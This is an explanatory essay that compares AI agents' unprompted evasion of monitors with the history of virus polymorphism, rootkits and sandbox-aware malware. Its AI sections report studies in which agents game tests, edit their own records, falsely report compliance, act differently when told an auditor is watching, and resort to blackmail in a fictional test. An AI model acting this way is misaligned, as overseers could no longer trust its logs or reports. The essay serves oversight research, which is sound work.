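# When AI agents evade detection without being told to: malware history and recent evidence compared

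## What counts as evading detection, and what counts as untrained

Detection evasion is any action that makes an overseer less likely to notice, or correctly classify, what a program or an AI agent does. People who write malicious software ("malware") have changed it to get past virus scanners for about as long as scanners have existed. Since 2025, AI agents built on language models have sometimes hidden their actions from filters, reviewers and logs without being told to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that agents in a security test at OpenAI in July 2026 altered parts of their own records because they wrongly expected the scoring program to read those records.

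Malware evades scanners because its author wants it to, but an agent that hides something unasked has no such author, and why it hides things is an open question. The answer matters to anyone who supervises agents by monitoring them. If agents hide things only on request, or because of a flaw in one training run, overseers can fix the request or the run and keep trusting their logs. But if agents tend to hide things whenever a monitor blocks a goal, the logs are least reliable in the runs that most need review.

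### How an agent works, and who watches it

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. A surrounding program gives the model its task, runs the tools the model requests in its text, and returns their output. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or a limit is reached. Most current models also reason in text, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. The transcript is the record of a full run, including the reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs.

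A scorer decides whether the task counts as solved. It may be a program that runs tests, or another model with a list of criteria. A monitor is a person, program or model that watches the agent and flags unwanted behaviour. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Process-level oversight means judging an agent by its steps, logs and reasoning as well as the outcome. It can catch a correct result reached by a forbidden method, which checking the outcome alone cannot. Its weakness is that the agent writes much of the evidence.

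Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and an update makes the high-reward attempts more likely. The score often measures something slightly different from what the developers wanted, and an agent that gets a high score in a way they did not intend is reward hacking.

The update also works on whole attempts, so whatever tends to accompany success grows along with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the size of this effect and arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection shifts the average of a trait. For any trait that one can read off the model's output, it comes to:

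ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, T is the average of s over all the model's outputs, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. Suppose 10 attempts in 100 conceal a shortcut, and a step makes each of those attempts 1.5 times as likely, which can happen even if the reward isn't based on concealment. The share rises to 15 in 100, and the covariance is the increase, 0.05.

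Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer attached. Only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation also implies that a trait cannot grow if it appears in no attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar rule for speed, in which each batch reinforces a behaviour in proportion to the behaviour's share of attempts multiplied by its average advantage in reward. A rare behaviour that earns high reward can therefore grow slowly for a while before it spreads.

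### Breaking a rule, keeping quiet, hiding, and behaving for the camera

People often use one term for four kinds of conduct. A delivery driver who speeds is breaking a rule. A driver who speeds and leaves it out of the day's report is also failing to report it. A driver who rewrites the logbook to make the trip look slower is hiding the speeding. A driver who slows down only near cameras is behaving differently under observation.

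An agent that falsifies its logs is evading detection under any definition. One that leaves something out of a report may be evading detection or may just be careless. One that behaves better when it is being observed hides nothing it does during the observation, but the resulting record is a poor guide to how it behaves the rest of the time. Common definitions blur these distinctions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, which combines concealment with a hidden aim. The same project, a collaboration with the testing organisation Apollo Research, counted "covert actions", which Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* quotes as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information", so omission and falsification fall into the same category.

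*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) measured all four separately. The experiment gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The models were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. They were also told that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, which no honest solution could achieve. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600, either by editing the tests or by writing the program to pass the contradictory test.

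The model's reasoning recognised the conflict in 97% of those 467 episodes, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. The final report explained the conflict clearly in 30% of episodes and misrepresented the code as following the specification in 22%. Many of the other reports mentioned the special case neutrally without admitting that it broke the specification.

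The models differed sharply. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its attempts, never clearly explained the conflict, and misrepresented its code in 64. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cheated in 83 of 120, clearly explained the conflict in 70 of those, and never misrepresented its code. Although Kimi usually disclosed its cheating, it was also the model most sensitive to observation. It cheated in 57 of 60 attempts when the instructions mentioned no auditor and in 26 of 60 when they said a human would review every file change.

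Ozer and Nti's results are tentative. They designed the analysis of concealment after reading the transcripts, and two language models did the coding. Across the five models in their preregistered test, the effect of the auditor notice was no longer statistically significant after correction.

How much an overseer learns also depends on which text the overseer reads. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 trials in which agents recommended a supplier that lacked a required certification, and found that the agents mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of them. How often a model failed to mention the rule did not track how often it broke the rule, so a more compliant model is not necessarily easier to audit. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that keep working on unfinished tasks, looked at final reports instead and found them much less candid. In 99 sampled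 violations across five of its models, 44 reports falsely claimed compliance, 35 described the action without calling it a violation, and two left the matter out.

The two sets of figures come from different tasks and models, so they do not directly measure the gap between reasoning and reporting. They do suggest that an overseer who reads only the final report would have trouble detecting rule-breaking. Still, a false report of compliance is weaker evidence of deliberate hiding than it looks, because the agent may have lost track of the rule during the task.

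### Where evasion can come from

Evasion is unprompted when no instruction the agent received asked for it, even if the task or setting encouraged it. Anyone with the full prompt can check this. Calling evasion "untrained" is a far stronger claim, because it covers the model's whole training history.

The simplest origin of evasion is an instruction. Some experiments tell or coach a model to hide, to test whether it can. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, separately measures when agents scheme voluntarily and which factors let them succeed once they have guidance. A high success rate under guidance is evidence of ability but little evidence of inclination.

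Training can also unintentionally reward evasion directly. If answers that look flawless score higher, a model can raise its score by hiding its mistakes. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, describes a case from the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model periodically wrote summaries to continue long tasks. Some of these contained instructions to conceal mistakes, which the model then often followed. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher reward.

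Evasion can also arise, more subtly, when penalties fall only on what a monitor detects. Suppose that only cheating passes a set of tasks, and that the monitor catches open cheating but misses disguised cheating. Open attempts lose their reward and disguised ones keep it, so ω is high exactly where disguise is present, and this positive covariance makes disguise more common. This is selection pressure, a process that keeps or strengthens whatever escapes a penalty, whether or not anyone intends evasion. Some attempts must already be disguised for it to start, but the disguise can be accidental. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that training against a model's visible reasoning may make it better at avoiding detection.

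Evasion may also come from recall of what a language model read in pretraining. In this stage, before any reinforcement learning, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, which is full of people who cover their tracks and fictional machines that deceive their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes models of 6.9 billion parameters pretrained with differing amounts of text about AI behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised misaligned behaviour, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut it from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects without removing them. The study measured misalignment in general, so it makes recall a credible source of evasion but doesn't show that it is the usual one.

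Finally, an agent may work out evasion on the spot when something blocks its goal and it reasons that it should get around the observer. People usually mean this when they say that an agent "invented" a trick, but training may still have contributed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario as presented. It includes evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that a run is a test, as well as any other thought about who may be checking. During training that aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment tasks, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 remarked on being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in such tests.

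### Why "invented" is hard to establish

When an agent that has read thousands of pages about malware alters a log, it may be repeating something it read, recombining pieces of it, or working out the idea from the obstacle it faces. These origins mix, and it is rarely possible to tell them apart from a single transcript because the log looks the same in each case.

The chain of thought is of limited help. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat it as an account of the action that may be unfaithful, and they use verbs such as "believed" only to describe the content of the reasoning text. They give the example of Anthropic, which in July 2026 explained several intrusions by its models mostly as operational failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that convenient answer. This changed the explanation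 of why the agents acted, but not the account of what each one did.

Training dates can rule out narrow kinds of recall. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude models had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. Most of its experiments used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the test, so those models could not have been recalling it, though they could have been recalling science fiction.

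The researchers considered three explanations. Training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. They now favour the third explanation. Misbehaviour rose when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories of admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

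That is persuasive, but it required a series of new training runs by the company that owned the model. Outsiders studying an incident usually have a prompt, some transcripts and the developer's explanation, which are often enough to show that the evasion was unprompted. Showing that the model invented it would require something like a model that had never read about concealment, and such a model could hardly be trained on ordinary human writing.

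### The questions to put to each case

Lemieux and Abouzeid rate their confidence that an agent acted separately from their confidence in the reason. For most of their incidents the first is high and the second medium or low. They also record separately whether the action was authorised, who could see it and when, and whether the agent concealed it. The same discipline suggests five questions for any case of apparent evasion:

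1. Who or what was the detector? A filter that blocks a command, a scorer that reads the result and a person who reviews the log each see something different, and an agent can be open with one while misleading another.
2. Did the agent know of it? Without some sign that it did, an action that happened to escape notice may be an accident. The knowledge can also be mistaken, since an agent may act on a check that does not exist.
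3. Did the detector stand between the agent and its goal? If so, the goal goes a long way towards explaining the evasion. Hiding from a monitor that blocked nothing and threatened no penalty would need another explanation, and would be more troubling.
4. Was an honest route open? When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome, cheating disappeared in all 280 attempts by the same seven models.
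5. What had training rewarded? A behaviour that nobody requested may still have paid well thousands of times before. Usually only the developer has the records that could settle this, and even the developer may have no more than a hypothesis.

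## How virus writers came to change their code: signatures and polymorphism

Most of these questions have known answers for computer viruses. A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The usual detector was a scanner that anyone could buy, including virus writers. Some of them later explained their aims.

### Searching for fixed strings

The earliest viruses made exact copies of themselves. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes how antivirus researchers used this to detect them. Researchers took each new virus apart and picked a signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of the virus and in no other program. The scanner searched every program on the computer for the signatures on its list. When the list grew long and the search became slow, developers limited the search to the parts of a file where viruses usually sat.

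Virus Bulletin (1990), a newsletter for antivirus specialists, printed signatures in its March issue for nearly all the PC viruses its researchers had seen. Readers could enter them into an ordinary disk utility. According to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, a chapter of a history by the antivirus company Dr Solomon's, many vendors took their signatures mainly from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner and competitors' products. This was cheap, and it worked as long as all copies of a virus shared some bytes.

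The Cascade virus encrypted most of its code with a key that depended on the length of the infected file, so this code looked different in files of different lengths. But the virus had to decrypt itself before it could run, so it also carried a short, unencrypted decryption routine. This routine stayed the same from copy to copy, and researchers took their signature from it.

Nobody has an account from Cascade's author of why the virus was encrypted. Chen and Robert's *The Evolution of Viruses and Worms* attributes the encryption of viruses in the late 1980s to the success of signature scanning. Ször and Ferrie's *Hunting For Metamorphic* describes encryption more broadly as an easy way to hide what the code did, which would also have slowed a human analyst.

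Detecting encrypted viruses by their decryption routines had a small drawback. These routines are short, and a short signature is more likely to appear by chance in an innocent program or to match the wrong virus. Nachenberg and other developers therefore added a second check, in which the scanner tried to decrypt a suspicious file and examined the result. This usually worked because most encrypted viruses used simple encryption schemes.

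### 1260 and the idea of polymorphism

Cascade's decryption routine was the same in every copy. Mark Washburn, an American programmer, wrote a virus that varied this routine from copy to copy, partly by adding irrelevant instructions. The virus was called 1260, after the number of bytes it added to a file. Viruses like this, whose copies look different but do the same thing, are called polymorphic. A scanner that searched for a sequence of bytes from one copy's decryption routine would miss the other copies.

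Polymorphism resembles biological mutation only loosely. As Nachenberg explains, a virus that altered itself at random would almost always produce copies that crashed their host programs and revealed the infection. The author of a polymorphic virus therefore has to work out in advance which changes will leave the virus working, and the code varies at random only within those limits.

The entry for the 1260 virus in Virus Bulletin's list of signatures reads "No search pattern is possible." Fridrik Skulason, the newsletter's technical editor, found that the longest sequence common to all infected files was three bytes. The Dr Solomon's history gives two bytes, and either length is far too short to search for. Skulason added that a purpose-written program could still detect the virus by testing for other features that infected files shared.

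Writing such a program took skill, which vendors who relied on other people's signatures often lacked. Two years later, according to the same history, many products still could not detect Washburn's viruses. The vendors who did write such programs had more false alarms, and a false alarm can cause a user as much trouble as a real infection.

Sources give different dates for this. Wikipedia's *1260 (computer virus)* says Washburn wrote the virus in the United States in 1989 and that it was isolated in 1990, while *First Report on 1260, aka V2P1* dates the first report to January 1990. Both can be right. Chen and Robert mention a polymorphic virus that reportedly appeared in Europe in 1989, and their description closely resembles 1260. If they mean the same virus, their location conflicts with Wikipedia's.

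By the usual account, Washburn wanted to show antivirus companies the limits of scanning for fixed strings. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Wikipedia calls 1260 a demonstration virus, which is consistent with his publishing the source code and basing his viruses on Vienna, an older virus that spread too poorly to cause an outbreak. Antivirus researchers expected imitators to reuse his code, but hardly any did, although many virus writers used the idea.

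### The outbreaks of 1991

Polymorphism reached ordinary users in April 1991 with a virus called Tequila. *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, the next chapter of the Dr Solomon's history, traces Tequila to a Swiss author who did not intend to release it. A friend stole a copy and planted it on the master disks of his own father, who sold shareware. A few scanners could detect Tequila by May, but not all the major ones could do so reliably until September. That month a second polymorphic virus, Maltese Amoeba, spread through Europe. By the end of the year there were a few dozen polymorphic viruses.

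Polymorphic viruses did not replace simpler ones. Virus Bulletin (1992) listed the 50 incidents that British users reported to it in April 1992. The polymorphic virus Tequila accounted for two and Cascade for three, although scanners had been able to find Cascade with a plain signature for years. A virus could evidently spread well without evading current scanners, presumably because many people did not run one.

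### The Mutation Engine

By the autumn of 1991 the better scanners had hand-written tests for each polymorphic virus. Around then a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger announced a virus that would take four billion forms. The Mutation Engine arrived instead, in January 1992. It was a component that other authors could attach to their own viruses to make them polymorphic, and it came with documentation and a sample virus.

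Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian researcher at the University of Hamburg, tested how well scanners detected infected files. Ször and Ferrie report that most scanners missed some of them, occasionally as many as 10%. A scanner that finds only 90% of infected files can leave a computer worse off than its user realises.

Suppose that a virus has infected 1,000 files and that the scanner misses one copy in ten. The user replaces the 900 infected files it finds with clean backups. The virus is still active in the other 100, so it infects the 900 clean files again and gives each new copy a new appearance. The next scan finds 810 of these, which leaves 190 that the scanner cannot detect. After n rounds the undetectable share is

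1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to about 65% after ten rounds and 90% after 22. Meanwhile the scanner reports 900 infected files, then 810, then 729. The Dr Solomon's history describes the same process with a miss rate of 1%, and notes that the user, seeing fewer infections each time, concludes that the virus is dying out. In fact the number of alarms falls because the scanner has removed everything it can recognise.

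The undetected copies build up only because nothing removes them. The engine gives every new copy a new form, whatever its parent looked like, so the offspring of an undetected copy are no harder to catch than any others.

When a user of the comp.virus newsgroup asked how anyone could know that a scanner would catch every variation, Bontchev answered that tests could prove only that a scanner was unreliable. A perfect score meant that the testers had not yet found a copy it missed. Stolz (1992), in *Re: SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files*, replied that a researcher who worked out the engine's method could, with difficulty, prove that a detector covered all of its decryption routines, because the engine could produce only a finite number of them.

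The longer-term answer came in the mid-1990s and relied on the fact that an encrypted virus must decrypt itself to run. In this technique, which Nachenberg calls generic decryption, the scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, until the virus decrypts itself. The decrypted body of a polymorphic virus was the same in every copy, so the old signature search worked again. Researchers could now add detection of a new polymorphic virus to a scanner in minutes or hours instead of days or months.

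Scanners had to decide when to stop simulating a program. Five minutes of simulation per program would catch nearly all such viruses, but no user would wait that long, and a scanner that stopped early could miss a virus that began with pointless instructions. Some virus writers later wrote viruses that interfered with the simulation itself. Others wrote "metamorphic" viruses, which rebuild their entire body in each copy and so never expose a constant one. Still, when Ször and Ferrie wrote about metamorphic viruses, they called most polymorphic viruses boring. A virus writer might spend weeks or months on one that a researcher could deal with in a few minutes or a few days.

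### What the authors wanted

Dark Avenger talked about his reasons to Sarah Gordon, an American who had become interested in virus writers after her computer caught a virus. *Inside the mind of Dark Avenger*, the interview Gordon published in January 1993, combines five months of messages, and she let him remove anything he did not want made public.

He told her he had started his first virus in September 1988 because he had read about viruses and nobody around him could explain them. He liked the idea of a program that could go where he could not. The American government could keep him out of the United States, he said, but "they can't stop my virus." He also enjoyed seeing his name in print and was delighted when Western scanners began to list his viruses. He regretted including code that destroyed data.

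Bontchev's *The Bulgarian and Soviet Virus Factories*, written about 1991, gives a harsher picture. It reports that Dark Avenger, asked why his viruses were destructive, answered that "destroying data is a pleasure." Neither source is neutral. Bontchev and Dark Avenger were enemies, and one of Dark Avenger's viruses froze the computer whenever it found a program carrying Bontchev's copyright notice. Dark Avenger told Gordon that Bontchev's articles had challenged people to write viruses and taught them how. He may have changed his mind about destruction between the two accounts, or given different answers to an enemy and to a sympathetic interviewer.

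Neither account explains why he built the Mutation Engine, only why he dedicated its sample virus to Gordon, who had once said that she would like a virus named after her. His pleasure at seeing his viruses included in scanners suggests one reason. Bontchev describes Bulgarian virus writers who sent their viruses straight to antivirus researchers, often without releasing them, and were content once a good scanner included them. These writers wanted the researchers' attention, and making a virus hard to detect was a way to impress them.

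In another of Bontchev's cases, a programmer he calls T.P. wrote a virus and then his own program to protect against it. He improved the virus until it got past the program, then improved the program, and repeated this until there were about 50 versions. T.P. said he was trying out ideas and learning how the operating system worked. He took care not to destroy data, but he shared his computer with other people, and several versions spread through them.

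If the usual account of Washburn is right, he was making an argument about scanners, while Dark Avenger wanted attention and T.P. wanted a puzzle. Gordon (1999), in *Virus Writers*, concluded from her later research that virus writers were not a homogeneous group. Their viruses still evaded detection in similar ways because they faced the same kind of detector. An analyst with only the code could have worked out which scanner a virus was built to defeat, but would have learned much less about why its author wanted to defeat it.

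### Evasion for people who had invented nothing

Most virus writers took their techniques from others. Bontchev describes an electronic bulletin board in Sofia where anyone who uploaded a new virus gained access to the whole collection. The board already held about 300 viruses, so writing a new one was easier than finding one it didn't have, and at least one person wrote a virus to gain access. The board also offered source code. By Bontchev's count, variants of four viruses whose code had become public made up about 20% of all known viruses.

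The Mutation Engine let authors make their viruses polymorphic without understanding polymorphism. Imitations soon followed, as did menu-driven kits. Chen and Robert write that these kits let people with little programming skill generate hundreds of viruses. The best-known virus made with such a kit is the Anna Kournikova virus of 2001, which spread by email disguised as a picture of the tennis player.

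Sharing a technique had a drawback for virus writers, because it gave defenders a single target worth a great deal of effort. Botezatu (2008), in *From Michelangelo to Self-Mutating Engine*, reports that far fewer viruses used the Mutation Engine than experts had feared, because virus writers realised that a scanner able to recognise the engine would catch everything built with it.

Later criminals, who wrote malware for money, could pay to test it against antivirus products before releasing it. *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service* (Paganini, 2018) reports that Scan4You, which two men ran from Latvia, let customers check their malware against as many as 40 products. Legitimate services also scan files with many products, but they pass the files to antivirus companies. Scan4You promised not to share anything, so customers could change a program and test it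 again until no scanner detected it, without defenders seeing it before its release.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* gives two examples of how customers used Scan4You. One customer tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from a retailer's stores, which cost the retailer some $292 million. Another developed Citadel, a malware kit that infected over 11 million computers. He built the Scan4You check into the kit so his own customers could test their malware without visiting the site.

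A jury convicted Ruslans Bondars, the operator of Scan4You, in May 2018. The Justice Department says he ran the service from at least 2009 until 2016, while Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* reports that it went offline in May 2017, after his arrest.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

Fred Cohen, who wrote some of the first experimental viruses as a graduate student, had shown before any of this that a perfect virus detector cannot exist. The proof in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, works by contradiction. Suppose that someone has a procedure D that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus, meaning whether it infects other programs. Now imagine a program C that applies D to itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

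C infects other programs if and only if D answers that C is not a virus.

If D classifies C as a virus, C infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D classifies C as harmless, C infects other programs, and D is also wrong. So no procedure can classify every program correctly.

Watching what a program does, instead of examining its code, runs into the same problem. Cohen points out that a compiler, which translates source code into runnable form, can be used to produce a new version of itself. By his definition that makes it a virus, though a legitimate one. Whether a particular use of the compiler is harmful depends on the input, so an observer would have to judge the input by its appearance, which the proof shows cannot be done without error.

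The theorem applies only to a detector that must give a definite answer about every possible program and never be wrong. It does not cover a scanner that may answer "uncertain" or that accepts some false alarms. For example, a program that flags everything misses no viruses, though it is useless in practice. The theorem also does not predict how often a real scanner will fail on real viruses. The 10% that some scanners missed in Bontchev's tests resulted from incomplete analysis of one engine, and Stolz's argument implies that better analysis of that engine could in principle have reduced the figure to zero.

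Cohen drew a similar distinction when he wrote that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, and any particular scheme can be defeated by some virus. Several years before the 1260 virus appeared, he had described a virus that varied its own text from copy to copy, and he expected harder-to-detect viruses to be more likely to survive. He thought that a range of viruses and defences might coexist, with each defence stopping only some of the viruses, and he did not expect either side to win outright.

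## How software came to hide its processes and recognise its observers

A polymorphic virus changes its code so that scanners don't recognise it. The Brain virus of January 1986, which most histories count as the first for the IBM PC, instead interfered with how the disk was read. It took over the part of a floppy disk that a computer runs first when it starts. If someone inspected that part while Brain was running, the computer displayed the original contents. Chen and Robert describe Brain as imitating the operating system functions that would normally have exposed a virus, so that nothing appeared wrong.

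Two brothers who ran a computer business in Lahore wrote the Brain virus. They told Time magazine that they had meant it to protect their medical software from illegal copying. The virus hid its code from inspection, but it contained the brothers' names, address and three phone numbers, and it usually changed the label of an infected disk to "©Brain". People in Britain and the United States called to demand that the brothers disinfect their machines.

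### Asking a compromised system about itself

Brain hid one part of a disk, but in the 1990s intruders on Unix, the operating system of many shared computers, began to hide everything they did. The account with full control of a Unix machine is called "root", and a rootkit was originally a set of altered copies of the administrator's tools. Once an intruder with control of the machine had installed it, the list of running programs left out the intruder's programs and the logs left out the intruder's visits. The earliest known rootkit dates from 1990, although MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006) places the first ones in the mid-1990s. By 2001 the Lion worm, which spread by itself between Linux computers, carried a rootkit that kept the system's logging program from recording events properly.

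Rootkits can hide programs because an administrator's tools get their list of running programs from the operating system. An intruder who controls the operating system can change that list before the tools display it.

The first rootkits altered only the tools administrators used to inspect a system, so a clean copy of the same tool could expose them. Later rootkits altered the core of the operating system, which all other programs, including antivirus software, depend on. A clean tool no longer helped because it got its information from the altered core.

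Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, had described an even deeper version of the problem in his 1983 Turing Award lecture. He imagined a compiler that secretly added a second password to the login program and copied this hidden behaviour into any new version of the compiler. A reviewer could read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong, because the alteration existed only in the compiler the reviewer was already using.

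### A record company's hidden software

In 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record label, distributed a rootkit to its own customers. The rootkit was part of XCP, a program that Sony BMG licensed from First 4 Internet, a small British company, to limit how often people copied its CDs. Sony BMG put XCP on 52 albums. *In the Matter of Sony BMG Music Entertainment* (2007), a complaint by the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, counts about 3 million discs sold. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, a study by the Princeton computer scientists Halderman and Felten, gives a figure of more than 4.7 million, which may include unsold discs.

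A customer who put one of these discs into a Windows computer had to accept a licence to hear the music. XCP then installed itself. It let the disc's own player read the music and fed noise to any other program that tried. The player could make three copies of the disc, and a file on the computer recorded how many remained.

A computer's owner can normally delete any program on it, and one who found the file that stored the count could have reset it to three after every copy. First 4 Internet therefore hid XCP's files and running programs from the owner. It also gave one of XCP's services a name that made it look like part of Windows, and the licence mentioned neither measure.

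For at least six months, no security expert noticed that some Sony BMG music CDs were installing hidden files on Windows computers. In the summer of 2005 John Guarino, who repaired computers in Manhattan, kept finding the same strange files on his customers' machines. His antivirus software did not flag them, but when he deleted them the CD drive stopped working. On 30 September he found them on his own computer and remembered playing a Sony BMG album the day before. He sent his logs to F-Secure, a Finnish security company, which installed one of the discs on an isolated computer and found files that Windows did not list.

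F-Secure warned Sony BMG about its rootkit in October, on the 4th according to *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007) and on the 17th according to MIT Technology Review. The label took no visible action until 31 October, when the programmer Mark Russinovich published his own discovery. *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit* (Hettinga, 2005) forwarded his post to a cryptography mailing list that day. Russinovich had been testing a rootkit detector he had co-written, and might have blamed a bug in it if the hidden files had had less suspicious names. He traced the files to a country album and found no way to uninstall them, so he deleted them by hand, which disabled his CD drive. He knew enough about Windows to repair the drive, but most customers did not.

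XCP hid any program whose name began with certain characters. Less than two weeks after Russinovich's post, malware appeared that used XCP to hide itself. Somebody also used it to defeat the cheat detector in the game World of Warcraft, according to Russinovich's follow-up post, now available as Microsoft's *More on Sony* (2005). Sony BMG's first web-based uninstaller left behind a component that any website could use to run code on the customer's computer. The label recalled the discs in mid-November.

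Sony BMG's settlement with the FTC in January 2007 barred the company from hiding copy-protection software in ways that kept customers from finding or removing it. The company also had to supply a working uninstaller and pay up to $150 towards each damaged computer. It did not admit to breaking the law.

### Whether hiding needs bad intent

Matthew Gilliat-Smith, the chief executive of First 4 Internet, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Sony aims at pirates* that "this whole issue is about intent", and that nobody had intended a security breach. He was probably right about the breach, which benefited neither company. But a company can intend to hide software without intending harm, and Halderman and Felten see little question that the vendor hid it deliberately. Mulligan and Perzanowski write that, from the companies' point of view, such security flaws "served as features rather than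 bugs."

It is less clear what Sony BMG itself knew. The label maintained that it had deployed the rootkit unintentionally. Mulligan and Perzanowski consider whether it made an honest mistake. It had given no public sign of a security review before release, and its supplier had mainly made software that filtered pornographic images. They find a calculated risk more plausible, partly because Sony BMG was slow to act on F-Secure's warning, but they think both probably played a part.

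Halderman and Felten describe how a record label could end up with hidden software it had not asked for. A start-up supplier with little reputation to lose will accept more risk than a large company, and a label that does not fully understand the product cannot insist on a safer one. If this happened with Sony BMG, the company asked for a limit on copying, and its supplier hid the software to provide one.

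XCP was under pressure to hide because it restricted the computer's owner, who had both the motive and the power to remove it. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007) argued that by forbidding such software to hide, the FTC had all but guaranteed that people would get around it. First 4 Internet could have disclosed the program and supplied an uninstaller, but this would have made the protection weaker. Hiding XCP did not make the protection strong either, since a customer could keep the program from loading by holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc.

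Sony BMG also sold discs with MediaMax, a copy-protection program from the American company SunnComm. MediaMax had no rootkit and was easy to disable once someone had found it, but it installed some of its files before the customer had seen the licence and left them there even if the customer refused the licence. Halderman and Felten doubt that two vendors adopted the tactics of spyware by coincidence. Both had a reason to keep customers uninformed, though they used different methods.

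The Sony case therefore shows that evasion does not need malice. Somebody at First 4 Internet still chose to hide the files, so the case is not evidence that evasion can arise without anyone deciding on it. The FTC (2007) did not need to determine the motive. Replying to a suggestion that it ban copy-protection software, it wrote that such software had legitimate uses. It objected to installing vulnerable software without adequate notice or consent, and to hiding it in a way that prevented its removal.

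### Programs that behave well under analysis

Antivirus companies could also run a suspect program in a sandbox, an isolated environment they controlled, instead of looking for hidden programs on an infected computer. The simulated computer that scanners used in the 1990s to make polymorphic viruses decrypt themselves was an early, limited version. In a full sandbox, the program runs for some minutes on what appears to be an ordinary computer, while software outside it records the files the program changes and the addresses it contacts. This suited companies that received far more suspect programs than their staff could analyse by hand. It also got around disguises in the code, since a program that steals passwords has to collect them and send them somewhere, whatever its code looks like.

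Malware authors responded with programs that first look for signs of analysis. A sandbox always differs from a real person's computer in some way, and a program can use any consistent difference to recognise it. A program that finds such a difference may stop, do something harmless, or wait until the analysis is probably over. The sandbox then accurately records what the program did, but the record is misleading about what the program would do on a real person's computer.

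Malware that avoids sandboxes also misses some victims, because some real computers resemble sandboxes. Suppose a program reaches 10,000 machines, of which 100 are sandboxes, and avoids any machine with a feature found on 95% of sandboxes and 1% of real computers. It avoids 95 sandboxes and misses 99 victims. If the feature spreads to 30% of real computers, the program still avoids 95 sandboxes but misses 2,970 victims. Something like this happened when businesses moved their ordinary servers onto virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. Many sandboxes were virtual machines too, but malware that avoided all virtual machines now missed valuable targets.

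Defenders made sandboxes more realistic and ran the same program in several environments to see whether its behaviour changed. Both methods take more time and equipment, and neither is conclusive. Innocent programs also behave differently on different computers, and a malicious program may do nothing in a sandbox without having detected it. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, carried out its sabotage only where it found particular industrial equipment. An analyst without that equipment would have seen no sabotage, whether or not Stuxnet could detect analysis.

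### Watching from outside

Because of rootkits, defenders learned to observe a system from outside it. The simplest way is to start the computer from a clean disk and list the files on its drive. The suspect operating system is not running, so a rootkit in it cannot change the results. The administrator can then compare this list with the one the system gave earlier, and any file missing from the earlier list is suspicious. The detectors that found XCP also looked for such discrepancies, but they ran within the infected operating system, so a rootkit designed to evade them might have succeeded.

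Examining a computer from outside usually means taking it out of service, and shutting it down erases anything that existed only in its working memory. An observer can watch a virtual machine from outside while it runs, but sees mostly raw data and has to work out which programs and files the data represent. Other software may also be running at a lower level than the observer's tools. In 2015 users found that some Lenovo computers had software in their firmware, the built-in code that runs before the operating system, that reinstalled Lenovo's programs after the owner removed them, even after a clean installation of Windows. Thompson's compiler is a reminder that the observer's tools may themselves be compromised.

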